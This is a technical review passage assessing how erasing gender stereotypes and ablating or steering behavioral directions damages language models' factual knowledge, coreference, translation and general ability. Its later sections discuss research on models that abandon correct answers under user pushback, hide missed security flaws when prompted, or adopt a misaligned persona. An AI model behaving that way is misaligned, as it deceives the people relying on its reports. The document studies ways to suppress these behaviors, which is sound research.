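Erasing gender stereotypes is most likely to damage a model's handling of factual gender, the concept most closely related to them. A model that no longer links "king" with "he" may use the wrong pronoun, or choose the wrong ending for a noun in German. Several experiments measure these losses, and some also check coreference and general fluency. The experiments use small open models, the newest being Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, so they are only indirect evidence about the largest current models.

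### Early results on masked language models

*DIFAIR* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) tested BERT and other models that fill in a masked word. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but the test is still useful. In 1,522 of its sentences, nothing indicates whether the missing word should be masculine or feminine. Another 984 contain a clue, as in "The lady made … Spurs debut", where the missing word is "her". A good model should favor neither gender in the neutral sentences and clearly favor one in the others.

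For each sentence, the researchers measured the gap between the highest probability the model gave any masculine word and the highest it gave any feminine word. Their *gender invariance score* is the harmonic mean of two numbers: the average gap on the gender-specific sentences, and 100 minus the average gap on the neutral ones. A harmonic mean is low whenever either number is low, so a model can't score well by ignoring gender everywhere. A human annotator scored 94, and the best unedited model, XLNet-large, scored 70.

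The gap doesn't depend on which gender the model favors, so a model that strongly favored "his" for the lady would score as well as one that just as strongly favored "her". The score therefore measures confidence about gender more than accuracy.

| Model | Method | Gap on neutral sentences | Gap on gender-specific sentences | Gender invariance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | None | 36.1 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
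| BERT-base | Counterfactual augmentation | 13.6 | 34.1 | 48.9 |
| BERT-base | Auto-Debias | 8.2 | 13.9 | 24.2 |
| BERT-base | Orthogonal projection | 39.5 | 59.5 | 60.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | None | 26.6 | 58.0 | 64.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | Counterfactual augmentation | 17.4 | 32.8 | 46.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | Orthogonal projection | 19.7 | 53.5 | 64.2 |

Auto-Debias finds prompts on which a model's predictions differ most between genders and trains the model to even them out. It narrowed both the unwanted gender gap on neutral sentences and the useful gap on gender-specific ones by about three quarters, so it weakened gender in general and hardly singled out stereotypes. Counterfactual augmentation, which trains the model on text with the gendered words swapped, was more selective in BERT-base, where it narrowed the unwanted gap by 62% and the useful one by 41%. In RoBERTa-base, however, it narrowed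 the useful gap more (43%) than the unwanted one (35%).

Orthogonal projection did the least damage, but it helped little in BERT-base, where the gap on neutral sentences grew slightly. It changes the training objective instead of inserting a fixed projection, so despite its name it isn't linear erasure in the sense used here. The other methods tested aren't linear erasers like INLP or LEACE either.

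The same method can damage one model much more than another. Training with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, reduced the gap on gender-specific sentences from 58 to 55 in BERT-base, but from 65 to 20 in BERT-large.

A model can also look fair because it has become worse at the task. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with no debiasing, had a gap of only about 6 points on neutral sentences. But on the gender-specific sentences, its first guess was a gendered word of any kind only 58% of the time, compared with 80% for BERT-base. Zakizadeh and colleagues found that most of the debiased models still chose gendered words but with less confidence. One exception was RoBERTa-base after training with ADELE, a method that adds small modules to the network. Its first guess was a gendered word only 16% of the time, down from 80%.

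### Pronouns after "waiter" and "plumber"

Holstege and colleagues tested linear erasers on three Llama models with prompts such as "The plumber wanted that". Each profession has a stereotype score (high for "plumber") and a factual score (high for "waiter"), both running from −1 for female to 1 for male. The researchers used SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE to erase the stereotype score from the last layer's hidden states, and kept the readout frozen. SPLINCE also protected the factual score.

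They then fitted a regression that predicts the log-odds of "he" against "she" from the two scores, and reported the results as multipliers. A factual multiplier of 15.71 means that raising the factual score by one unit, from a neutral word to a fully male one, multiplies the odds of "he" by 15.71. A multiplier of 1 means the score does not affect the odds.

The last column of the table converts the factual multiplier into a chance of error. The conversion counts only the two pronouns and assumes they are equally likely after a neutral word.

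| Model | Eraser | Stereotype multiplier | Factual multiplier | Chance of "she" after a factually male word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 6% |
| Llama 2 7B | SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 14% |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 8% |
| Llama 2 7B | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 4% |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 3.84 | 20.20 | 5% |
| Llama 2 13B | SAL | 0.84 | 4.81 | 17% |
| Llama 2 13B | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 | 6% |
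| Llama 2 13B | SPLINCE | 0.81 | 33.24 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAL | 0.87 | 3.50 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 | 7% |

All three erasers removed the stereotype about equally well but affected factual gender very differently. They all delete the same single direction, so these differences come entirely from their ranges. In Llama 3.1 8B, the chance of a wrong pronoun is nearly twice as high with SAL as with LEACE, though SAL erases no more of the stereotype.

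SPLINCE kept more factual gender than LEACE in every model, but it didn't keep it constant. The multiplier rose by more than half in both Llama 2 models and fell by almost a third in Llama 3.1 8B.

The erasers' guarantees apply only to the data used for fitting, so these changes don't contradict SPLINCE's. If the guarantees held exactly on the test prompts, the stereotype multiplier would be 1 and SPLINCE would leave the factual multiplier unchanged, because the log-odds between two words are a linear function of the hidden state at the last layer. But the researchers fitted the erasers on 219 professions and tested them on 101 others. They also had only 2,409 fitting prompts, fewer than the 5,120 dimensions of a hidden state in Llama 2 13B, so their estimate of the covariances was probably rough.

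The overshoot in the Llama 2 models may have another cause. If the two scores were positively correlated in the fitting prompts, SPLINCE would have stretched the factual signal, as in the earlier calculation with skewed biographies. The researchers chose test prompts in which the scores were uncorrelated, so the stretch would show up there as a larger multiplier. Balancing the two scores in the fitting prompts would test this explanation, but the explanation can't account for Llama 3.1 8B, where the multiplier fell.

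Erasing at several layers made the results erratic. In Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE's factual multiplier was 37.94 when the researchers edited the last three layers, 15.09 for the last five and 78.17 for the last nine. LEACE stayed near 14 for three and five layers but reached 26.12 for nine. With five layers, both methods also lowered the stereotype multiplier to about 0.64, so the model now associated "plumber" with "she". Overshooting the original factual multiplier doesn't remove factual gender, but it is an unintended change, and a value five times the original suggests that the edit pushed hidden states far outside their usual range.

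### Erasing gender in the weights

Limisiewicz and colleagues ran a similar test on edits to feed-forward weights. They measured the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" instead of the log-odds, and regressed it on the same two scores. A factual coefficient of 0.333 means a fully male word raises the difference by 33 percentage points compared with a neutral one.

The table compares two edits to the same layers. DAMA with LEACE erases every dimension that covaries with stereotypical gender, while 2DAMA keeps a few of those dimensions that mostly encode factual gender.

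| Model | Edit | Stereotype coefficient | Factual coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.234 | 0.311 |
| Llama 2 7B | DAMA with LEACE | 0.118 (50% kept) | 0.171 (55% kept) |
| Llama 2 7B | 2DAMA | 0.128 (55% kept) | 0.187 (60% kept) |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| Llama 2 13B | DAMA with LEACE | 0.098 (40% kept) | 0.159 (49% kept) |
| Llama 2 13B | 2DAMA | 0.119 (49% kept) | 0.206 (64% kept) |
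| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| Llama 3 8B | DAMA with LEACE | 0.084 (32% kept) | 0.157 (47% kept) |
| Llama 3 8B | 2DAMA | 0.140 (53% kept) | 0.209 (63% kept) |

The paper concludes that 2DAMA preserves factual gender to a significant extent with only a slight increase in bias, which is a fair description of Llama 2 13B but understates the increase in Llama 3 8B. In Llama 2 13B, sparing dimensions added 0.047 to the factual coefficient and 0.021 to the stereotype coefficient. In Llama 3 8B, it added 0.052 to the factual coefficient and 0.056 to the stereotype coefficient, leaving the latter two thirds higher than after DAMA with LEACE.

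A weaker edit without any protection would also keep more of both kinds of gender, so 2DAMA needs to beat that alternative. One can estimate it by drawing a straight line between the unedited model and DAMA with LEACE, then reading off the factual coefficient where the stereotype coefficient equals 2DAMA's:

| Model | Factual coefficient expected from a weaker edit | Factual coefficient after 2DAMA |
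|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.183 | 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.182 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.212 | 0.209 |

By this estimate, protection clearly helped in only one of the three models. Real edits of intermediate strength may not fall on a straight line, so running them would be a better test. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that 2DAMA separates the two kinds of gender in general.

2DAMA also reduced the models' bias towards "he" when the subject had no factual or stereotypical gender. All three models favoured "he" by 8 to 10 percentage points before editing and by 2 to 5 points afterwards. The original DAMA, which erases a preset number of dimensions, instead raised this bias from 8 to 14 points in Llama 3 8B. It also kept only about a quarter of both the factual and stereotypical coefficients in that model, so it removed the two kinds of gender almost equally.

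The share of covariance that an edit removes poorly predicts how the model will behave. 2DAMA erased about 99% of the stereotypical covariance and 54% to 69% of the factual covariance in the edited layers of Llama 2 13B, but the model kept 49% of its stereotype coefficient and 64% of its factual coefficient. Gender information from earlier layers and from the attention layers still reaches the model's output.

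### Why the two pronoun tests disagree

LEACE seems to do much more harm when applied to the weights than when applied at the last layer. DAMA with LEACE, which edits the weights, kept about half of the factual coefficient in every model. At the last layer, LEACE kept 91% of the factual effect in Llama 2 7B, 93% in Llama 2 13B and 69% in Llama 3.1 8B, measured on the log-odds scale.

The size of the edit is probably one reason. Holstege and colleagues deleted one direction at one layer, while 2DAMA deleted hundreds of dimensions in each of twelve layers, even though it erases slightly less than DAMA with LEACE.

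The result also depends on the measure. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 4%, and an edit moves half of each to other words, leaving 30% and 2%. The difference shrinks from 56 points to 28, which would count as a large loss of factual gender even though "he" is still 15 times as likely as "she". Measuring only those odds would show no loss, although the model now often continues with something other than a pronoun. Anyone running such a test should therefore report the odds and the total probability of the pronouns separately.

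### Coreference

WinoBias tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to, in sentences such as "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because he won the lottery". In half the sentences, the pronoun's gender matches the stereotype for the profession it refers to, and in the other half it goes against the stereotype. A model that relies on stereotypes is more accurate on the sentences that match them.

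| Model | Stereotype gap, unedited | DAMA with LEACE | 2DAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.6 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.8 | 18.8 | 18.7 |

Both edits by Limisiewicz and colleagues narrowed the gap considerably, and sparing factual gender made almost no difference. This is expected, because neither "mechanic" nor "clerk" has a factual gender, so the model has to find the answer from the meaning of the sentence. WinoBias is a reasonable test of whether an edit reduces stereotyping, but it can't detect much damage to factual gender. A sentence about a king and a queen would test that better.

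A narrower gap also doesn't necessarily mean better coreference, because the gap can narrow when the model gets better at sentences that go against the stereotype or when it gets worse at sentences that match it. Separate accuracy figures for the two kinds of sentence would show which happened.

Holstege and colleagues measured how accurately each model named the right profession out of 40, using 792 sentences to fit their erasers and another 792 for testing. SPLINCE raised accuracy more than SAL and LEACE did in two of the three Llama models, with a particularly large gain on sentences that go against the stereotype. They don't name the exception in the text, and they give the individual scores only in a chart.

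This is good evidence that an erasure can improve coreference, but the researchers erased whether a sentence matches the stereotype, not gender. That label depends on the combination of pronoun and profession, so erasing it can leave the pronoun's gender untouched. SPLINCE also had an advantage over SAL and LEACE because only it used the correct answers in the fitting sentences.

In Llama 2 7B, the improvement disappeared and accuracy fell as the researchers applied SPLINCE to more layers. They suspect the number of protected professions is the cause, which fits the earlier calculation that each additional protected concept can force a larger edit.

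### Fluency and reasoning

Limisiewicz and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity on Wikipedia text, where a lower number means the model predicts the text better. They tested reasoning with ARC, a set of science questions with an easy part and a harder one called Challenge. In the paper's table, every model, edited or not, scores far higher on Challenge than on the easy questions, so the column labels are almost certainly swapped. The table here corrects them.

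| Model | Edit | Perplexity | ARC easy | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 21.28 | 70.2 | 42.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | DAMA with LEACE | 23.81 | 68.3 | 41.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2DAMA | 23.66 | 67.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 19.68 | 72.6 | 46.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | DAMA with LEACE | 19.67 | 71.3 | 46.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2DAMA | 19.90 | 71.2 | 46.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | – | 67.1 | 39.9 |
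| Llama 3 8B | DAMA with LEACE | – | 63.0 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2DAMA | – | 63.5 | 37.9 |

The paper describes these losses as insignificant. That seems right for Llama 2 13B. But 2DAMA raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity by 11%, or about 0.15 bits per token. This is small compared with the damage from erasing part of speech, but it is still real damage for an edit that should affect only gender. Llama 3 8B lost the most on ARC, about four points on the easy questions.

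The researchers left out perplexity for Llama 3 because its vocabulary differs from Llama 2's, so the two models' perplexities can't be compared. But the edited and unedited versions of Llama 3 share a vocabulary, and comparing their perplexities would show how much the edit hurt fluency in the model whose reasoning scores are most concerning. The researchers suggest that they may have edited too many of Llama 3's layers.

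2DAMA, which spares factual gender, did slightly better than DAMA with LEACE on some of these measures and slightly worse on others, so sparing factual gender didn't reliably protect general ability. Testing whether the losses come from removing gender information would require deleting the same number of random dimensions from the same layers.

### Translation

English nouns rarely mark gender, but German and Czech nouns often do. Translating "the doctor" into German requires choosing between "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin", so a translation model needs factual gender information more than an English chatbot does.

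Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R 13B, a version of Llama 2 trained for translation. They measured quality with chrF, which compares character sequences with those in a reference translation. They also used WinoMT, which tests whether the translated profession has the right gender. The stereotype gap is the difference in score between professions that match the gender stereotype and those that go against it, and the gender gap is the difference in score between men and women.

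| Language | Edit | chrF into English | chrF from English | Stereotype gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | None | 57.0 | 58.1 | 30.5 | 3.7 |
| German | DAMA with LEACE | 56.7 | 55.4 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| German | 2DAMA | 56.7 | 54.8 | 22.6 | 3.3 |
| Czech | None | 68.6 | 53.8 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| Czech | DAMA with LEACE | 68.2 | 50.1 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| Czech | 2DAMA | 68.1 | 49.9 | 18.0 | 14.6 |

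Translation into English hardly got worse, while translation from English lost about three to four points. COMET, a second measure of quality, fell by more than a point for translation from English and by at most 0.1 for translation into English. This pattern is consistent with damage to gendered endings, which matter only when the output is German or Czech. But the researchers fitted the edit on prompts that ask for German or Czech output, so the edit may have damaged other things the model uses to write those languages.

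The growing gender gap is a more serious problem. In Czech, the edits reduced stereotyping but widened the gap between men and women from 2 points to between 15 and 18. 2DAMA prevented this in German but not in Czech. A setting that spares more dimensions reduced the Czech gap to 7.2, but in German it produced a gap of −10.1, larger than the original and in the opposite direction. The paper treats lower values as better, so this result appears as an improvement in its tables.

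Damage also spread to languages that the researchers hadn't used for fitting. When they fitted 2DAMA on German prompts alone, the gender gap in Czech rose from 2.1 to 21.6. They never fitted it on Russian, but the Russian gap rose from 25.7 to between 31 and 33 whichever prompts they used. Stereotyping fell in all three languages too, so at least some of what the edit removes is common to them. A developer who fits an eraser on English text should test every language that the model's users speak.

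The size of the improvement in German is unclear, because the paper gives two stereotype gaps, 22.6 and 14.4, for what appears to be the same edit.

### Removing neurons instead of directions

In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) investigated why stereotypes and factual gender are hard to separate. They compared prompts that state a gender, such as "She identifies as", with prompts that only suggest one, such as "The nurse identifies as". For each kind of prompt, they looked for a *circuit*, a small set of connections that reproduces at least 80% of the model's performance when the other connections are disabled.

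In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for predicting gender from a stereotype fully reproduced the model's performance when the prompt contained a pronoun instead. Some of this overlap is expected, since both prompts call for the answer "female" or "male". But on average, circuits for prompts with those answers also recovered 73% of the performance on prompts that call for "he" or "she", slightly less than the 77% they recovered on prompts that call for "female" or "male". Predicting gender from a stereotype and from a pronoun therefore appear to share more than the final step of choosing a word.

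The researchers then disabled the individual neurons (single numbers inside a feed-forward layer) that contributed most to stereotyped predictions. This removes some of the network's existing coordinates rather than the directions that covary with gender, so it isn't subspace erasure, and it doesn't make the hidden state linearly guarded. The results are evidence of entanglement, but not of how much damage LEACE would do in the same models.

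The table gives the expected word's average share of the combined probability of that word, its opposite and a neutral alternative such as "they". For stereotype prompts, the expected word is the stereotyped one, so a lower share is better until both genders are equally likely.

| Model | Edit to 50 neurons | Stereotype prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 67.7% | 91.5% |
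| Llama 3.1 8B | Set to zero | 47.0% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Set to their average | 61.5% | 88.2% |
| Olmo 7B | None | 63.7% | 90.1% |
| Olmo 7B | Set to their average | 49.8% | 57.5% |

In Olmo, the edit damaged factual gender more than twice as much as it damaged stereotypes. The model preferred the correct word on 99% of factual prompts before the edit and on only 73% after it.

The two edits to Llama both replace a neuron's value with a constant, either zero or the neuron's average, so they destroy the same information. But setting the neurons to zero lowered the score on factual prompts by 12 points, while setting them to their averages lowered it by only 3. Most of the larger loss must therefore come from shifting the neurons to an unusual value. Linear erasure can cause the same problem, which is one reason to include the constant that keeps the average hidden state unchanged.

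Veloso and Schütze also tried avoiding the shared neurons by zeroing 50 neurons in Llama that mattered for stereotyped predictions but not for factual ones. This preserved factual gender but left the stereotypes in place, with the shares of factual and stereotyped predictions each changing by no more than 0.3 points. Deleting 50 random neurons had no measurable effect either.

Some of the edited models also produced fewer pronouns. The researchers collected Olmo's ten most likely next words for each prompt that called for a pronoun after a stereotyped subject. Zeroing five neurons reduced the total number of personal pronouns in these lists from 308 to 130 and increased the number of base-form verbs from 232 to 344. Balancing "he" and "she" is of little use if the model continues with an ungrammatical verb instead.

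StereoSet, a standard bias test, can miss this damage because it has no separate test of factual gender. It offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated completion for each sentence. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed 50 neurons in Llama, the stereotypical share fell from 65.3% to 62.6% and the anti-stereotypical share rose from 26.3% to 27.6%. These changes suggest a mild improvement, but neither was statistically significant on the 104 sentences tested. The same edit lowered the model's performance on factual prompts by 12 points. The gender-specific sentences from DIFAIR were more sensitive. On only 49 of them, zeroing ten neurons significantly narrowed the gap between masculine and feminine words, from 45.6 points to 40.3.

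## What removing behavioral directions costs

Researchers also erase directions linked to behaviors, such as dishonesty or abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, and usually call this *ablation*. Most measurements of side effects, however, come from steering, which pushes hidden states along a direction without deleting anything. The two edits can damage a model in different ways, so the side effects of steering are only indirect evidence about those of ablation.

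### Finding a behavioral direction

The usual method starts with two sets of examples, one in which the model shows the behavior and one in which it doesn't. Researchers average the hidden states of each set at a chosen layer and subtract:

v = average hidden state with the behavior − average hidden state without it

This is the direction that SAL deletes for a two-way target, so projecting v out of that layer achieves linear guardedness on those examples.

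But v includes everything that differs between the two sets. If a model's flattering answers are longer than its frank ones, the direction partly encodes length. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) describes such vectors as mixtures of several concepts and cites two side effects from earlier work. Steering towards happiness made a model comply with harmful requests, and steering towards awareness of gender bias made age bias worse.

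Better-matched examples can reduce this problem. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked models trivia questions, objected to the answers, and recorded when a model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Models may switch more often on hard questions, so a simple difference of averages could separate hard questions from easy ones. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore used only questions on which the same model sometimes switched and sometimes kept its answer. They took the difference within each question and averaged over questions.

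They also tested whether each direction could detect switches on questions not used to fit it. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen switch scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen case of holding firm, so guessing would score 0.5. None of the models with 3 billion parameters or fewer reached the required 0.70. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.78, Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.72 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.71.

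### How deletion differs from steering

Suppose that hidden states average 3 along the direction when a model gives in and 1 when it holds firm, with equal numbers of each. The table shows what different edits do to these averages:

| Edit | Gives in | Holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Projection | 0 | 0 |
| Projection plus a constant that keeps the overall average | 2 | 2 |
| Steering by −2 | 1 | −1 |

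Steering keeps the two groups as far apart as before, so a linear classifier can still distinguish them. Both projections remove the difference, but the plain projection moves every state to 0, which is typical of neither group. If the averages had been 13 and 11, it would have moved the states by 11 to 13 units to remove a difference of 2. Setting neurons to zero instead of to their average causes the same problem.

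Researchers who ablate behavioral directions often omit the constant term. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, replaces each hidden state h with h − (h·v̂)v̂, where v̂ is the behavioral direction scaled to length one.

Where the edit is made also matters. *The Pain Axis* (2026), which studies how models represent harm directed at themselves, tests edits to the weights and to the hidden states at one layer, a band of layers or all layers. It also measures how much of each hidden state still lies along the direction during generation, which helps check whether the deletion worked.

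Editing only the last layer will probably do too little. Earlier layers have already used the direction by then, and the effect of giving in may already be present as a higher score for a particular wrong answer, which can depend on entirely different directions. Deleting the direction at every layer prevents this, but it also gives any disruption more layers in which to build up.

### How much of a behavior ablation removes

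When Aamir and Bin Adil deleted the capitulation direction from every layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers fell by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3), or about a quarter. The same procedure had no clear effect on Llama 3.1 8B, whose direction had barely passed the test, or on Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose direction had failed it.

The paper concludes that how well a direction detects a behavior predicts whether deleting the direction will change that behavior, but three models are weak evidence for this. The interval for the effect in the 1.5-billion-parameter model ran from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 2.1, so the true effect could be as large as the one measured in the 7-billion-parameter model.

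The design also misses one kind of collateral damage. Ablation can change a model's first answer, so the researchers compared only questions that the model first answered correctly both with and without ablation. This makes the comparison of switches fair, but if ablation causes the model to lose a fact, the question about it is excluded. Comparing the accuracy of first answers with and without ablation would measure that loss.

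Small effects also depend on how the model runs. Aamir and Bin Adil found that switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed 10% to 12% of the labels on model responses. The edited and unedited models should therefore run on the same software at the same precision.

Ablation removed more of the behavior in two other experiments. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) used a Qwen2.5 model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Deleting a direction for this misaligned persona lowered the rate of misaligned responses from about 21% to about 10%. A random ablation, matched for coherence, left it near 22%. The matching matters because a model can also produce fewer misaligned responses by becoming incoherent. But both edits could have damaged coherence, so the matching doesn't rule out that damage.

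In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ablation reduced the number of derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one split of the data and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in another. Ablating a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed responses, but changed the wording of 42 and 44. A change in wording is therefore weak evidence of damage, since even ablating a random direction usually causes one.

Steering along a direction sometimes changes a behavior even when deleting the direction does not. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found this for a direction linked to Gemma 3 27B's choices between pairs of options. Deleting it changed 1% to 2% of choices, even at the layer where steering worked best, while random deletions at the same layers changed 4% to 25%.

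The paper's preferred explanation is that the model's choices depend on many directions, so they don't require this one. It also suggests that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small an edit to matter, but this is hard to reconcile with the effect of removing single random directions. Alternatively, the random directions may have overlapped with a large component that most hidden states share, though this would need testing. Deleting such a direction without adding a constant would shift every state.

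Confirming that an ablation removed its target doesn't show whether it harmed anything else. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that deleting a concept's direction removed 66% of the separation between classes on average, while deleting random directions removed almost none. But a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions should barely affect the separation between any two classes. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the researchers found a relevant direction, and it doesn't test whether the model kept its general abilities.

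Fewer studies measure general ability after ablation. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) found that removing the refusal direction changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, by at most 2.1 percentage points in six models. A broad exam can miss narrow losses, such as the wider gender gap in Czech translations after gender erasure.

### Steering Llama towards 14 behaviors

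Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured much larger losses under steering. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that selects features associated with a described behavior and chooses how strongly to activate each one. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many separate components.

The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B towards 14 behaviors, including humor, concision and empathy, while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. They compared steering with asking for the behavior in the prompt. Another model rated how well each response showed the behavior (up to 5) and how coherent it was (from 1 to 5).

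| Model | Method | Behavior | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B | Steering | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | None | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B | Steering | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

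Accuracy was 20 points lower with steering than with prompting in the smaller model and 13.5 points lower in the larger one. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance. Prompting did the least harm, but on average it hardly changed the behavior score in the 70-billion-parameter model.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between behaviors. In the smaller model, steering towards a concise, diplomatic or persuasive style left accuracy at about 61%. Steering towards humor lowered it to 32%, and steering towards an educational style lowered it to 25%, about what guessing among four options would give. In the larger model, the educational style did less damage, leaving accuracy at 62%, but a motivational style lowered it to 36%.

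Some of the lost accuracy may come from badly formatted answers. The researchers marked a response as wrong if it lacked the tag required before the answer, and these responses were often incoherent. A model that reaches the right answer but fails to tag it has lost the ability to follow the format, which is still collateral damage, but it may still have the knowledge.

The behavior itself is probably not the main cause of the losses, because in the smaller model, adding a prompt to steering increased both the behavior and accuracy. But the experiment didn't include a random edit of the same size, so it can't show whether the damage came from what the chosen features represent or from how far the edit moved the hidden states.

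### Honesty and compassion in Llama 3.3 70B

The cost also depends on which hidden states an edit moves. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave models malicious system prompts and used steering to counteract them. One kind of prompt told the model to hide a failure, such as a security flaw it had missed in a code review. The other made it dismissive towards people in distress. The researchers steered towards honesty in the first case and compassion in the second, using three methods:

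- *Uniform steering* adds the same vector to every token. A strength of 4 means four times the distance between the average honest and dishonest states along the direction.
- *Target steering* moves only tokens on the dishonest side of a classifier's boundary. It sends them all to the same position, which lies a chosen number of standard deviations beyond the honest average.
- *Mirror steering* moves the same tokens, but in proportion to their distance from the boundary. A strength of 1 reflects a token to the same distance on the other side.

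For compassion, the two sides of the boundary are compassionate and dismissive. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B at the strengths the researchers selected. They steered at layer 26 for honesty and layer 29 for compassion. Without steering, the model scored 82.2% on MMLU.

| Goal | Method | Strength | Honesty or compassion score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Uniform | 4 | 24 to 75 | about 69% |
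| Honesty | Target | 36 | 24 to 77 | 65.8% |
| Honesty | Mirror | 4 | 24 to 62 | 78.9% |
| Compassion | Uniform | 2 | 25 to 78 | about 75% |
| Compassion | Target | 24 | 25 to 75 | 78.3% |
| Compassion | Mirror | 3 | 25 to 71 | 82.1% |

Target steering lowered MMLU accuracy by 16 points when used to restore honesty, but by only 4 when used to restore compassion. Mirror steering lowered accuracy the least in both cases, but it also restored the least honesty and compassion. Its smaller accuracy loss may therefore come partly from steering less, and comparing the methods at equal honesty would show how much.

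Herbster and colleagues attribute the 16-point loss to where ordinary text falls relative to the classifier's boundary. They trained the classifier to separate honest from dishonest accounts of a failure, not to recognize text that needs no correction. In Llama, the hidden states for neutral text, such as exam questions, fell around the boundary or on its dishonest side. Target steering therefore "corrected" tokens that had nothing to do with honesty.

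A calculation shows why this hurts target steering more than mirror steering. Suppose the boundary is at 0, dishonest states average −2, honest ones average 2, and the honest states have a standard deviation of 0.5. At the strengths used for honesty, the methods would move tokens by these distances:

| Token's position | Uniform | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (typically dishonest) | 16 | 22 | 16 |
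| −0.1 (neutral, just below the boundary) | 16 | 20.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 (neutral, above the boundary) | 16 | 0 | 0 |

If a neutral token falls just below the boundary, target steering moves it almost as far as a dishonest one, while mirror steering barely moves it. A strength of 36 standard deviations is less extreme than it sounds, because the researchers calculated the standard deviation from averages over whole responses, which vary less than individual tokens do.

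The explanation fits the results for Qwen3.6 27B, where target steering towards honesty preserved general ability. But it can't be the only reason that steering towards honesty reduced general ability more than steering towards compassion did in Llama. Uniform steering ignores the boundary, yet it lowered scores by about 13 points for honesty and only 7 for compassion. The honesty setting was twice as strong, which may explain some of that difference.

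Anyone using a threshold should therefore first run neutral text through the unedited model and check which side of the boundary it falls on. If much of it falls on the wrong side, the threshold needs to move or the classifier needs neutral examples. Running neutral text first is also useful before plain ablation, which has no threshold and edits all text. If neutral states have a large average component along the direction, deleting that component without adding back a constant will shift them all.

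Coherence scores didn't reveal the 16-point loss. The researchers considered only settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence score the model had with an honest prompt. Target steering towards honesty qualified, scoring 87 out of 100 compared with 95 for the honest prompt. The text was still fluent, but the model had become much worse at answering exam questions. Sprejer and colleagues likewise found only a moderate correlation, about 0.3, between a response's coherence and its correctness.

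Steering caused other damage in long conversations. With uniform steering towards compassion, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a response rose from about 4% to about 18% over ten turns. At strengths of 4 or more, responses also grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Mirror steering caused the least repetition.

Capability loss can also make steering look more successful than it is. Herbster and colleagues steered the impostors in Among Us, a game in which impostors lie to the other players. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to greater honesty, arguing that neither method measurably reduces ability. But target steering used the same honesty vector that lowered this model's MMLU score by 16 points, so some impostors may have lost because they played worse.

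### Side effects on other behaviors

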